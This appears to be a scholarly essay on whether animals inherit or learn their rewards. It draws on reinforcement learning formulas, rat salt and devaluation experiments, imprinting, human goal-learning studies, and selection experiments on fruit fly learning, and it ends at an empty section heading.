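# Learned and innate motivation: when changing environments favour learning what to want

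## Background: fitness, reward and two speeds of adaptation

Animals inherit some wants and learn others. Hunger and the avoidance of pain seem to need little learning, while a liking for a particular food, place or companion usually comes from experience. Biologists, psychologists and machine learning researchers have all asked which wants are inherited and which are learned, and why natural selection would leave any to be learned.

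A population's genes change slowly, while the conditions its members live in can change quickly. One argument is that a genome therefore cannot specify in advance everything that will be worth pursuing, so selection should favour animals that learn what to want by altering their own reward signals. The main rival view is that even when conditions change faster than genes, a handful of fixed, inherited rewards may be enough, provided the animal is good at learning how to get them.

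### Selection is slow, learning is fast

Fitness is an organism's expected success in leaving descendants. Heritable variants that raise fitness become more common over generations, so a population comes to fit its surroundings without any individual having to learn about them. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* (Shea, 2012) describes an example in a hummingbird, the purple-throated carib. Males grow bills that match the short, straight flowers of one plant, and females grow longer, curved bills that match the flowers of a related plant. A bird's bill grows to fit the flowers without the bird measuring them, because birds in earlier generations left more offspring if their bills fitted.

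*The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* defines learning broadly, as a change in behaviour that results from an individual's own experience. Because learning happens within a life, it can deal with things that change within a life. But *Hard limits to cognitive flexibility*, a study of ants and their scent trails, points out that an animal has to grow and maintain the nervous tissue for learning, and that it will make poor decisions while it gathers information. An animal therefore gains little by learning a response that is always right.

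Some flexibility within a lifetime comes from an inherited conditional rule. For example, the water flea *Daphnia pulex* grows defensive armour only if it detects chemical traces of predators while it develops (*The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009). Its surroundings affect whether it grows armour but don't change the rule. An inherited rule for reward can have the same form.

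Selection and learning also affect each other. When the environment changes slowly, selection can keep up by itself. When it changes faster, according to *How learning can change the course of evolution*, learning adjusts behaviour to the changes and selection makes the learning more efficient. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) describe evolution as slowly shaping an internal reward function, which determines what agents learn, while learning quickly adjusts what they do to get reward. They add that other evolving animals are part of each animal's environment, so the behaviour that makes an animal fit keeps changing while selection is still bringing reward into line with it. Reward and fitness are therefore different things, and the match between them may be poor at any given moment. *Neuroethology of reward and decision making* describes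 rewards as goals that "tend to enhance survival and mating success", which leaves room for rewards that do not.

### A hungry animal and a box of food

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent (an animal, a robot, a program) can improve by trial and error when its only feedback is a number for how well things are going. It grew out of research on animal learning, though most people who use it build machines. *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, by Barto, Singh and Lewis, gives a simple example in which a simulated animal lives on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box holds food. When the animal opens a box, the lid stays half open for one time step, and the food escapes unless the animal eats it then.

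The *state* is everything the animal can sense, namely its location, whether it is hungry, the position of each box's lid, and whether there is food on its square. Its *actions* are stepping in any of four directions, opening a box, and eating. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. *Reward* is the internal signal that strengthens or weakens behaviour during learning, represented here by a number r. The *reward function* is the rule that sets how much reward each situation or event produces. *Learned value* is a learned prediction of future reward. The animal keeps such a prediction, Q(s,a), for each state s and action a. Q(s,a) is an estimate of how much reward will follow if the animal takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards, with later reward counting for less. The animal usually takes the action with the highest Q, but occasionally tries one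 at random.

After each action it corrects the prediction by the Q-learning rule:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s′ is the animal's state after the action, and max Q(s′,a′) is the value of the best action available there. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. The bracketed term is the error in the old prediction, and α, also between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error corrected in each update.

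Take α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, start every Q at zero, and let food give a reward of 1. By luck the animal opens a box and eats. The value of eating at a half-open box goes from 0 to 0.5. Some time later the animal stands hungry in front of a closed box and opens it again. Opening brings no food by itself, so r = 0, but the best action in the new state, eating, now has a value of 0.5:

Q(closed box, open) = 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225

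Opening a box has gained value although it has never produced reward. With more meals, the value will spread to the square beside the box, then to the square before that, until the animal walks straight to the box from across the grid. Psychologists call a similar effect secondary reinforcement, in which a stimulus that has repeatedly come before food starts to act as a reinforcer itself.

A second animal has a slightly different reward function, in which moving a lid produces a reward of 0.2. The first time it opens a box, before it has ever eaten from one, the value of opening rises to 0 + 0.5 × [0.2 + 0 − 0] = 0.1. An observer would see much the same growing habit of opening boxes in both animals, but the first opens them for the food, while the second would open them even if they were all empty.

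### Why reward comes from inside the animal

The update rule does not determine r. Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that the mathematics takes the reward signal as given, and counts this as an advantage because the same theory then applies to any source of reward. Unlike an engineered system, an animal has no one to write its reward function.

An animal's reward signals come from its own nervous system. The usual textbook diagram can obscure this because it has two boxes, agent and environment, and shows reward arriving from the environment alongside whatever the agent senses. Barto explains that the "agent" in the diagram is only the part of an animal that learns from reward. The rest of the animal, including the circuits that generate reward signals, belongs in the "environment" box. When an animal eats a food pellet, for example, its nervous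 system generates the reward signal that follows. A different nervous system, or the same one on a different day, might produce no signal.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, make this exact for bodily needs. Let H be the body's present state, K the change that a meal brings, and d(H) the distance of the body's state from its set point, the level that is best for it. Reward is the amount by which the distance shrinks:

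r = d(H) − d(H + K)

Suppose the set point for some nutrient is 10 units and a meal supplies 3. If an animal at 4 units eats the meal, its distance from the set point falls from 6 to 3, for a reward of 3. If an animal already at 10 eats it, the distance rises from 0 to 3, for a reward of −3. The same food gives opposite rewards because the reward function, like the water flea's rule, is conditional. The function itself has not changed, so an animal that turns away from food when full has not learned to want something new.

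Real animals' expectations of food can lag behind the reward it currently gives them. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, recounts an experiment in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat their fill. As long as pressing brought no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. Once food began to arrive, the full rats stopped within a few trials. The update rule predicts this if the rats learned the value of pressing while hungry and needed new experience to lower it. But Barto describes an experiment by Mollenauer in which rats trained while hungry to run down an alley for food slowed down immediately when tested without hunger. So bodily state can apparently also affect behaviour directly, at least in some tasks.

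Tying reward to bodily needs also leaves open what determines the set points. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) observe in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that homeostatic theories attribute these to evolution. Barto and colleagues distinguish two searches. Natural selection searches across generations for a good reward function (in their formal version, the one with the highest expected fitness), while an individual searches during its life for good predictions of the reward it has inherited. On this account, the individual inherits a complete reward function. Rigoli notes that current theories of decision-making typically assume this, and that researchers have rarely asked explicitly whether an initially neutral outcome can become rewarding through learning.

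### What "innate" means

A reward is innate if an inherited rule makes the animal find it rewarding without the relevant experience. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour as an evolved characteristic, tested for innateness by raising a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species. If it sang the normal song the following spring, they counted the song as innate. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that such an experiment shows only that the bird did not need whatever the experimenter had withheld. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, agreed by the 1960s.

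Lehrman was right, but we can still call a behaviour "innate" if we specify which experience is missing. Barto and colleagues reason this way about curiosity, arguing that children explore so soon after birth that they have had little opportunity to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort. This is decent evidence that curiosity doesn't come from learning that link, though other early experience may still play a part.

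Most of the trouble with calling something innate comes from what people then infer. In 1991 the biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings of the word, including "present at birth", "unchanging throughout development", "shared by all members of a species" and "not learned". Only "not learned" is close to the sense used above. Shea argues that, at least in human psychology, no single property links these features closely enough to infer one from another.

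Innate tendencies can appear late. Infants attend to faces early but to where someone is pointing only months afterwards, and Lancaster University's glossary entry *Innate (1)* treats both tendencies as innate. Learning can also change innate tendencies. Crayfish approach blue light without training but can learn to avoid it, and flies explore new places incessantly but move less if moving repeatedly brings punishment. Individuals also differ in their innate tendencies. Rigoli expects sweetness to attract some people more than others, even if everyone finds it rewarding.

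Addictive drugs are hard to classify. Rigoli is willing to class them as innate rewards because they produce euphoria in virtually everyone, but repeated use changes the nervous system and therefore how much the user values the drug. If that change lasts, it is strictly a form of reward revision, a change in the reward function itself during one lifetime. However, it changes the weight of an old reward without creating a new one, and selection seems unlikely to favour it.

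Gorostiza (2018), in *Does Cognition Have a Role in Plasticity of "Innate Behavior"?*, doubts that any behaviour is strictly innate or learned, since experience can modify all behaviour to some extent and learning itself needs inborn mechanisms. That seems true of whole behaviours, but the question about rewards is narrower. It is which parts of the reward function would exist without a given experience.

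### Three things an animal could learn

The animal with the boxes could learn any of the following.

1. *What to do.* It improves its policy: it finds the way to a box, and it eats at once when the lid is half open.
2. *What predicts reward.* It acquires learned value: a half-open lid means food, so the sight of one begins to reinforce whatever led to it.
3. *What counts as reward.* Its reward function changes: moving a lid used to give r = 0 and, after some experience, gives r = 0.2, whether or not the animal wants food.

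Q-learning uses a single table of numbers both to choose actions and to make predictions. In the "adaptive critic" methods that Barto describes, a separate component learns to predict reward, and a rise in its prediction reinforces the action that caused it. In both cases, r comes from a rule that learning does not change. The moving lid could become a learned reward, something that experience has made rewarding in its own right, only if a further process rewrote that rule, and the update formula contains no such process.

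Rigoli distinguishes means from ends. Opening a fridge is a means to get the chocolate inside, and it would become an end only if it were worth doing for its own sake. All three kinds of learning can produce the same behaviour, so telling them apart requires special tests, such as spoiling the food after training and seeing whether the animal still works for the signal that used to precede it. The claim that changing environments favour learning what to want is about r, so an animal that finds a new way to get food, or a new sign of it, is not yet evidence for that claim.

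## Learning a new reward or learning what predicts an old one

A rat presses a lever that only switches on a light. Perhaps the light used to come before food and the rat still expects some, in which case the light has learned value. Or perhaps the rat's history with the light has made it worth having whether or not food follows, in which case it is a learned reward.

To state the difference exactly, write the reward function as

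r = R(x, b; θ)

where x is an event, b is the state of the animal's body, and θ stands for whatever in the rule experience might alter. A light that comes before food can have a high learned value while R gives the light itself nothing. A learned reward requires a change in θ, after which the light produces some r of its own, whatever follows it.

This notation would let us treat the animal's whole history as one more input to R, and then no reward function would ever change. Animals might all inherit the complete rule "stay near whatever you met on your first day" and still come to want different things. It seems more useful to call it reward revision when a lasting trace of experience changes how much reward the same event produces in the same bodily state, provided the change does not depend on expecting something else to follow.

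### Withdrawing the food, or spoiling it

Psychologists have two standard ways to undermine an animal's expectation of reward. In extinction, they keep presenting the light but stop delivering the food. In devaluation, they make the food worthless, often by pairing it with something that makes the animal ill. They can also check whether the light will train a new response, because an old one can persist out of habit without any kind of reward.

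Learned value can pass all of these tests for a while. Suppose the light has a learned value of 0.8, and take α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 as before. The experimenter disconnects the food and gives the rat a new lever that switches on the light. After one press, the value of pressing rises from 0 to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.36. The light has trained a new response, although no press has led to food. But the light now comes on without food, so its value halves each time, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2. The value of pressing also falls, and is below 0.07 after the sixth press. If experience had turned the light into a learned reward worth 0.2, the value of pressing would settle at 0.2.

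The two explanations make different predictions only in the long run, and how long that is depends on how fast the animal learns. If a rat stops pressing after a week, we can tell fairly clearly which explanation is right, but we learn very little from seeing that it is still pressing after an hour.

Devaluation seems to offer a quick test of which kind of learning has occurred, because an animal that expects spoiled food should stop working for it at once. Rigoli relies heavily on one such experiment, published by Parkinson and colleagues in 2005. They taught rats that a cue came before sugar water, then gave them sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes them sick. The rats later still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Burke and colleagues reported supporting results in 2008. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself, and that this proves such learning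 can change the reward function.

That seems too strong. The result does suggest that the rats were not reasoning from the lever to the cue and from the cue to the sugar water. But a stored prediction would also persist after the poisoning, because it is only a number attached to the cue and does not change until the rat meets the cue again and nothing good follows. An agent with an adaptive critic and a completely fixed reward function would therefore press the lever too.

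Part of the disagreement is about words. Rigoli has in mind an animal that plans by searching a tree of possible outcomes, with a reward function that assigns a number to each outcome. If stored predictions supply some of those numbers, then the cue is an end for the purposes of planning. But r has not changed, and enough presses that produce the cue without the original reward should bring the cue's number back to zero. Better evidence of a new reward would be rats that kept working for the cue day after day without slowing down.

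### The Dead Sea salt experiment

An animal can also suddenly acquire an apparently new want without any change in what it has learned or in its reward function. The clearest demonstration is *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013), which used twelve rats and a 9% sodium chloride solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats will not normally drink this, so the experimenters delivered it into their mouths through a tube.

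Before each dose of salt, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound. A different lever on the opposite wall, with its own sound, came before a dose of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The solutions arrived whether or not the rats pressed the levers. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

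After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats one night with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic the signals of sodium shortage. Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt and almost never experience this state (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*). The next day the levers came out again, without the solutions.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and within a few seconds were gripping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change and they still ignored the blank one, so they had not become more interested in levers in general. Over 80% of the rats also made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when something tastes pleasant, although the salt solution had tasted disgusting every time they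 had tried it.

The experimenters let the rats taste the salt again only after this. The rats now reacted positively to it forty times as often as on any previous day, and their disgust reactions fell by more than half. The taste did not make the lever more attractive than it already was. That night the rats drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with under 3 ml normally. After several days with free access to salt, their sodium was back to normal. The lever had lost its attraction and become partly repulsive again, although the rats had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the shortage.

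The Q-learning rule of the previous section cannot produce this result by itself. Every pairing had pushed the value of the lever down, and no good experience had pushed it up. The rats must have remembered which taste followed the lever and then evaluated that taste afresh, according to what their bodies needed at the time. Zhang and colleagues represent the effect of bodily state by a factor κ, which equals 1 in the state in which the animal was trained. Leaving out later rewards, the motivational pull of a cue is

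pull = r + log κ

If r = −1 and κ = 1, the pull is −1. If sodium shortage raises κ to 20, the pull becomes about −1 + 3 = 2, with no new learning. The formula describes the reversal more than it explains it, because it doesn't include the mechanism that raises κ for salt but not for sugar.

That something is presumably an inherited rule. In the notation above, b changed and θ did not. The rats had learned what the lever meant, but they had never been short of sodium, so they could not have learned that salt is good in a shortage. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* calls such effects alliesthesia and lists everyday examples, such as warmth being more pleasant to someone who is cold. Brain recordings are consistent with this. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes dopamine neurons whose activity falls below its resting level when a rat with enough sodium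 tastes salt. In a sodium-depleted rat, the same taste produces larger peaks in activity than sugar does.

The return of avoidance supports this reading. If the rats had learned to want salt, they should have kept wanting it for at least a while after the shortage ended. Robinson and Berridge allow that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat a piece of metal as attractive. They also note that in some earlier experiments rats did not choose actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it again in the new state, much as Balleine's full rats had to eat before they stopped pressing. These are open questions about how animals use what they have learned, and they give no reason to think that the reward function changed.

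### Allport's sailor and the secondary-drive account

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that many human motives outlast the needs that produced them. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) gives several examples. A man goes to sea to earn a living, and years later, as a wealthy banker, he still longs for the sea. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his high standards cost him money. A student picks a course because the hour is convenient and ends up absorbed in the subject for life. Allport argued that in each case a means has become an end, and its remaining link to the original motive is "historical, not functional". He called this functional autonomy.

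Allport was arguing partly against what psychologists later called the secondary-drive account. It holds that a few bodily drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, motivate all behaviour, and that we want other things only because we associate them with satisfying those drives. A sailor, for example, loves the sea because he once got his food by working there. The account is simple, and it makes the risky prediction that a motive acquired this way should fade once it no longer helps to satisfy the original drive. Allport accepted that this happens to a dog trained to salivate at a bell, which stops salivating unless food follows at least occasionally. Behaviourists could also explain why an old interest returns long afterwards. Someone who has always fished in fine weather may feel the urge to fish on a fine day in the city.

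William McDougall, who traced all motives to instincts, raised a different objection. If practice turned means into ends, he argued, people should feel an ever stronger urge to walk or get dressed. Allport replied that a skill motivates behaviour only while it is incomplete. Someone learning to drive is eager to do it, but after mastering it they just use the car to get somewhere. He thought science and art continue to motivate people because nobody ever finishes them.

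This is a reasonable answer to McDougall, but it considerably weakens the case that people learn new rewards. If incompleteness drives people, a single inherited reward for making progress could explain the motivation of the scientist, the musician and the workman, each of whom happened to find that reward in a different activity. The reward function would then be fixed, and ordinary learning would explain the differences between them.

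Allport's everyday examples also lack the controls needed to settle the question. The banker no longer earns his wages at sea, but the sea may still offer him company, fresh air and a rest from banking. Allport mentions phobias that last a lifetime after a single accident. But a person who avoids trains after a crash never has the uneventful journeys that would correct the prediction of danger, and the Q-learning rule leaves the value of an untried action unchanged. Learned value therefore predicts that the fear will last, provided the person can keep away from trains.

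His animal evidence includes one case where the original reason for the behaviour had plainly gone. W. C. Olson put collodion, which dries to a film, on rats' ears, and the rats tried to clean it off. A month after the experiment began, they were still making far more cleaning movements than other rats, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. This may be a habit, which is a change in policy rather than in reward. To show that cleaning had become rewarding, Olson would have had to find that the rats would learn something new for the chance to do it.

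Money, which psychologists usually class as a secondary reward, is hard to test because people can keep buying things with it, so extinction never begins. When hyperinflation makes banknotes worthless, people mostly stop trying to accumulate them, as one would expect if the notes were only a secondary reward. Allport's miser, who hoards money long after the need for thrift has passed, seems to be an exception, but he may keep saving out of fear of poverty, which even unspent money protects against. The case would be convincing only if the miser hoarded notes that no shop would accept.

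### Cloth mothers, flavours and ducklings

According to the secondary-drive account, infants love their mothers because their mothers feed them. Harry Harlow tested this in the 1950s. He separated newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave each two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. For half of the infants, only the wire mother provided milk. These infants drank from the wire mother but spent far more time clinging to the cloth one, and they ran to it when frightened.

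Harlow's result is strong evidence against hunger as the source of attachment, but much weaker evidence that the infants had acquired a new reward. Touching something soft may be rewarding from birth, and the infants could have valued the cloth figure because they had learned that it provided softness. A devaluation test would be to replace an infant's own figure with a copy made of rough material, offer an unfamiliar figure as soft as the original beside it, and see whether the infant still preferred the copy weeks later.

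Experiments with flavours are similarly ambiguous. Experimenters can give a rat two flavoured drinks and pump a sugar or starch solution into its stomach whenever it drinks one of them, and plain water whenever it drinks the other. The rat comes to prefer the flavour that accompanied the nutrients, and the preference can last through many sessions after the infusions stop, as it would if the flavour itself had become rewarding. But food affects the body slowly, so the rat may need many drinks to find out that the nutrients have gone. Rats also tend to show this preference more strongly when they are hungry. That fits an expectation of calories, but it fits equally well with the flavour having become rewarding in its own right to a hungry animal, as salt is to one short of sodium.

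Filial imprinting is a better candidate. Newly hatched ducklings and chicks follow the first conspicuous moving thing they meet, which is normally their mother but can be a person or a box. In experiments, they will also learn a new response, such as pecking a disc, to bring the object into view, without getting food or warmth for it. Two hatchlings of the same age and in the same bodily state will work for different objects if they met different objects first. This looks like reward revision by the criterion given earlier. It also lets an inherited rule pick out a particular mother whose appearance no genome could specify.

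One could dispute this conclusion. Chicks that have not yet imprinted on anything will work to switch on a flashing light, so conspicuous stimuli are evidently rewarding to them from the start. Perhaps the colour and shape of the imprinted object are only signs that movement will follow. But then any object that moved as much should be just as rewarding, and imprinted birds tend to avoid unfamiliar moving objects. Fear of the unfamiliar could explain some of that avoidance, but it does not obviously explain why the bird will work for the object it knows.

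### When an experimenter sets the goal

People can apparently use something as a reward even if it has never been paired with another reward. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2022) found that people could learn from abstract images that stood for success, even though the images were new to them and so had no earlier association with food, money or praise. Brain scans showed reward-like signals in dopamine circuits when a goal image appeared.

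Molinaro and Collins describe two follow-up experiments in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, so guessing would have been correct about 33% of the time. In some blocks, a correct response earned "+1" on the screen. In others, each trial began with two fractal patterns, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and the participant's response then produced one of the patterns without its label. When the patterns changed on every trial, 90 participants averaged 65% correct with goal patterns and 79% with points. When the same two patterns were used throughout, another 93 participants averaged 76% with goal patterns and 79% with points.

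So an instruction is enough to turn a meaningless pattern into a useful learning signal, but this does not show that the pattern itself becomes rewarding. Rigoli points out that someone who follows an experimenter's instructions may attach no value to the instructed outcome, treating it only as a means to feeling capable, escaping boredom or earning the experimenter's approval. The participants would then have had a fixed reward for success and used the fractal only to recognise when they had succeeded. The dopamine signals do not rule this out, since dopamine neurons also respond to cues that predict reward.

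Participants started with no preference between the two patterns that stayed the same, but by the end they rated the goal pattern about two-thirds of a point higher than the other on a five-point scale. This could be the beginning of a learned reward, because the preference came from experience and participants expressed it after the task was over. It could also be an effect of familiarity, because people tend to like what they have seen often, and participants who were right three-quarters of the time were shown the goal pattern as feedback about three times as often as the other one.

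*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026), a more recent paper by the same researchers, proposes how a temporary goal could become a lasting reward. They suggest that a person at first holds the goal in working memory (the small store of information that the mind keeps active) and compares each outcome with it. This uses capacity that would otherwise help with learning. If the goals stay consistent, the person reduces them to a simple rule, such as "purple is good", and stores it in long-term memory. Evaluating an outcome then takes little effort.

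Six experiments give this proposal some support. In one, learning got steadily worse as the number of goal patterns in a block rose from one to four, although only one mattered on any trial. In another, participants saw eight geometric figures that varied in shape, colour and filling. They learned better when a single feature separated goals from nongoals than when they had to consider all three together, even though each figure appeared equally often. In further experiments, extra repetition did not help when there were too many goals to hold in mind, and learning was worse when an image was a goal on some trials and a nongoal on others.

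If people learned a rule in an afternoon for which outcomes are rewarding, and stored it, that would be very close to reward revision. But the experiments measured how well people learned while the goals were in force. Molinaro and Collins leave open how the brain might carry out the process, and they note that the link they found between recognizing a goal quickly and learning well is only a correlation. A further experiment could bring the participants back a week later, tell them there is no longer any goal, and test whether they learn new responses to make the old goal image appear and keep making those responses.

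An earlier review, *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023), gives a broader reason for taking goals seriously. People put scarce time and effort into Sudoku puzzles and races, and evolution has hardly had time to supply a separate reward for each pursuit. This is a fair argument against a long list of innate rewards, but a short list could still be right. A single inherited reward for reaching whatever goal a person has adopted would cover Sudoku, marathons and fractals, though we would still have to explain why a person adopts one goal and not another.

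### How strong the cases are

Imprinting is the only one of these cases that gives good evidence of reward revision. It creates a lasting attraction that depends on experience, trains new behaviour, and does not seem to depend on an association with food or warmth. With goal images, people can change what they treat as success almost at once, but it is unknown whether any of the change outlasts the task. Flavour preferences, Harlow's monkeys, the devalued cue and most of Allport's examples are ambiguous, because a fixed reward function with slow or stale predictions would produce much the same behaviour. Learned value is enough to explain ordinary uses of money, and the salt experiment is not evidence of reward revision.

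Imprinting also fits poorly with the idea that animals learn what to want because the world keeps changing. A duckling learns one missing detail of an inherited rule, once, within days of hatching, and the result is then hard to change. This helps it learn which bird is its mother, which differs from one duckling to the next, but is much less useful to an animal whose surroundings change again afterwards.

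## Which kinds of environmental change favour learning

Biologists usually describe learning as an adaptation to change, but some kinds of change make learning useless. If oranges are always the best fruit for a fly's larvae, an inherited preference for laying eggs on oranges is enough. If the best fruit changes every few minutes, finding out which is best now doesn't help the fly decide where to lay its next eggs. As *On the Evolution of Learning* observes, when the past and present carry no information about the future, there is nothing to learn, and an animal that devotes resources to the ability to learn gains nothing from it.

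In 1991 the biologist David Stephens proposed that the value of learning depends on when change happens relative to an animal's lifetime. He argued that learning is most useful when conditions differ between generations but stay regular within each one. An animal's experience is then a good guide for the rest of its life, even though the choices that suited its ancestors may no longer suit it.

Stephens later made this more exact with Aimee Dunlap. Their *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009) splits change into two quantities. *Fixity* is how often the same action is best from one generation to the next, and *reliability* is how often an individual's experience correctly indicates the best action. Low fixity favours learning and low reliability works against it, though people might call an environment "changeable" for either reason. In *Reliability,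 uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2016) use this distinction to address what they call a paradox, that change can select both for and against learning. Theorists also commonly use the word loosely. In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) compared several models and found that "change" meant markedly different things in them.

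### When learning pays

Suppose an animal has two options, of which one is right. Choosing correctly is worth 1 and choosing wrongly is worth 0. An animal with an inherited choice succeeds with probability p. A learner succeeds with probability q, but pays a cost c, in the same units, whether it succeeds or not. Their average payoffs are p and q − c, so learning wins when

q − c > p

In the simplest case, the environment's fixity, p, is the fraction of generations in which one particular option is best, and its reliability, q, is how often experience points to the right option. If p is 0.6, q is 0.85 and learning reduces the payoff by 0.1, the learner averages 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75, while an animal that inherits a tendency to always take that option averages 0.6. If fixity rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the inherited choice does better, by 0.8 to 0.75. It also does better if fixity stays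 at 0.6 but reliability falls to 0.65, because the learner's average drops to 0.55.

The inequality also explains why faster change can first help learning and then hurt it. If each option has been best equally often over the generations, p = 0.5. Let a learner identify the option that is best now with probability 0.95, and let s be the probability that the best option switches before the learner can use what it knows. The learner succeeds if it was right and nothing switched, or if it was wrong and a switch happened to rescue it:

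q = 0.95(1 − s) + 0.05s

With a cost of 0.1, the learner's advantage over the inherited choice is 0.35 when s = 0, 0.17 when s = 0.2, and −0.01 when s = 0.4. If the best option never changes, even between generations, p can reach 1 and the learner does worse than the inherited choice by 0.15.

Comparing averages is the right method if animals of the same generation meet different conditions. If the whole generation meets the same conditions, a bad year affects all of an animal's relatives, and the growth of its lineage depends on the product of success across generations. Suppose an inherited preference brings a success of 0.9 in six generations out of ten and 0.1 in the other four. The ordinary average is 0.58, but the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) is only about 0.37. A learner with a steady net success of 0.5 would therefore do better in the long run, even though its ordinary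 average is lower and it fails the inequality. Change that affects a whole generation at once thus favours learning somewhat more than the simple formula suggests.

### Flies, fruit and quinine

Fruit flies are good subjects for testing these ideas because a generation takes about two weeks. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki published the first such experiment in 2002, and Mery's *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003) describes it in full. In each generation, the researchers put 150 flies from each population into a dark cage for three periods of three hours. The cage held two dishes of jelly for the flies to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. During the first period, one jelly also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The researchers then supplied fresh dishes without quinine and bred the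 next generation from 250 eggs that the flies laid in the third period on the fruit that had not been bitter.

Quinine made pineapple bitter in one generation and orange bitter in the next. An inherited preference for either fruit would therefore be right only half the time, the lowest possible fixity with two options. Reliability was perfect because the fruit that had been bitter was always the wrong choice. Eight populations were kept under these conditions, and eight control populations had the same dishes and alternation but no quinine.

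At the start, the quinine had no measurable effect on where the flies laid their eggs a few hours later. From about the fifteenth generation, the flies in the experimental populations consistently laid more of their eggs on the correct fruit than the control flies. They learned faster and remembered longer. A single 45-minute exposure to bitter jelly changed their preference, while the control flies needed 135 minutes to learn to avoid pineapple and 225 to learn to avoid orange. After longer training, the experimental flies still showed an effect three hours later, while the control flies showed none after two. The improvement also carried over to apple and tomato jellies, which the experimenters had not used in breeding them.

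Without training, the two groups had the same preferences, so selection had improved learning without giving the flies a new inherited preference. Mery estimates that by generation 23 the improvement gave a 15% advantage in geometric mean fitness. Learning improved much more slowly in the second half of the experiment. An accidental insecticide poisoning at generation 27 wiped out two populations and shrank others, and Mery suspects that the survivors had lost some of the genetic variation that selection needs.

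This is good evidence that flies evolve better learning when there is something reliable to learn. It is weaker evidence that change between generations matters, because the correct fruit alternated for both groups, and the control flies differed in having no useful experience. To test the effect of change, the experimenters needed another group for which quinine always marked the same fruit. They were also breeding such populations, and the result was surprising.

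### What the better learners paid

Mery describes two disadvantages in the flies that had evolved to learn well. Their larvae competed less successfully for food than control larvae, whether or not they ever learned anything. In a separate experiment, he gave some flies a learning task every day and kept others in similar conditions with nothing to learn. The flies given the task laid fewer eggs and became worse at learning.

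Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, found that selection for better learning had also shortened the flies' lives. They then tested other populations selected for long life and found that these flies learned almost 40% less well when young, although the difference disappeared with age. Because selection for either trait worsened the other, the short lives are much less likely to have been an accident of one set of populations. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, suggests that such trade-offs could explain why fruit flies have not already evolved to learn better, even though they clearly have the genetic variation to do so.

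The cost c therefore has at least two parts, one for having the ability to learn and another for each use of it. If conditions change often during a lifetime, an animal incurs the second part repeatedly. Mery infers that very frequent change could select against learning for this reason, quite apart from making experience less reliable.

A learner's poor early choices count separately, because they lower q instead of raising c. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle an unfamiliar flower efficiently, and some young birds die because they are still bad at finding food. Suppose an animal guesses at its first four choices, with a 50% chance of being right, and is right 90% of the time afterwards. If it makes 20 such choices in its life, then

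q = (4 × 0.5 + 16 × 0.9) / 20 = 0.82

If it makes only five choices, q falls to 0.58. An inherited choice that is right 70% of the time would then do better than learning, however little energy the animal's nervous tissue used. In the first animal's case, the inherited choice would do worse than learning as long as c was below 0.12. An animal that faces the same decision many times therefore has much more to gain from learning than one that faces it once or twice.

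Breeders can select for better learning even when these costs would outweigh its benefits in nature. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes such an experiment on parasitic wasps. The researchers let females lay eggs in hosts on a yellow or a blue background, and a day later placed them in a tube with a yellow end and a blue end. Only wasps that went to the colour they had been trained on could found the next generation. Within ten generations, all four selected populations had become better at forming associations. This shows that the wasps had plenty of genetic variation in learning ability, but not that better learners would leave more offspring outside the laboratory. In Mery and Kawecki's design, a fly could also contribute more to the next generation by laying more eggs, so selection favoured better learning only if its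 benefits outweighed any reduction in the number of eggs laid.

### Changing one component at a time

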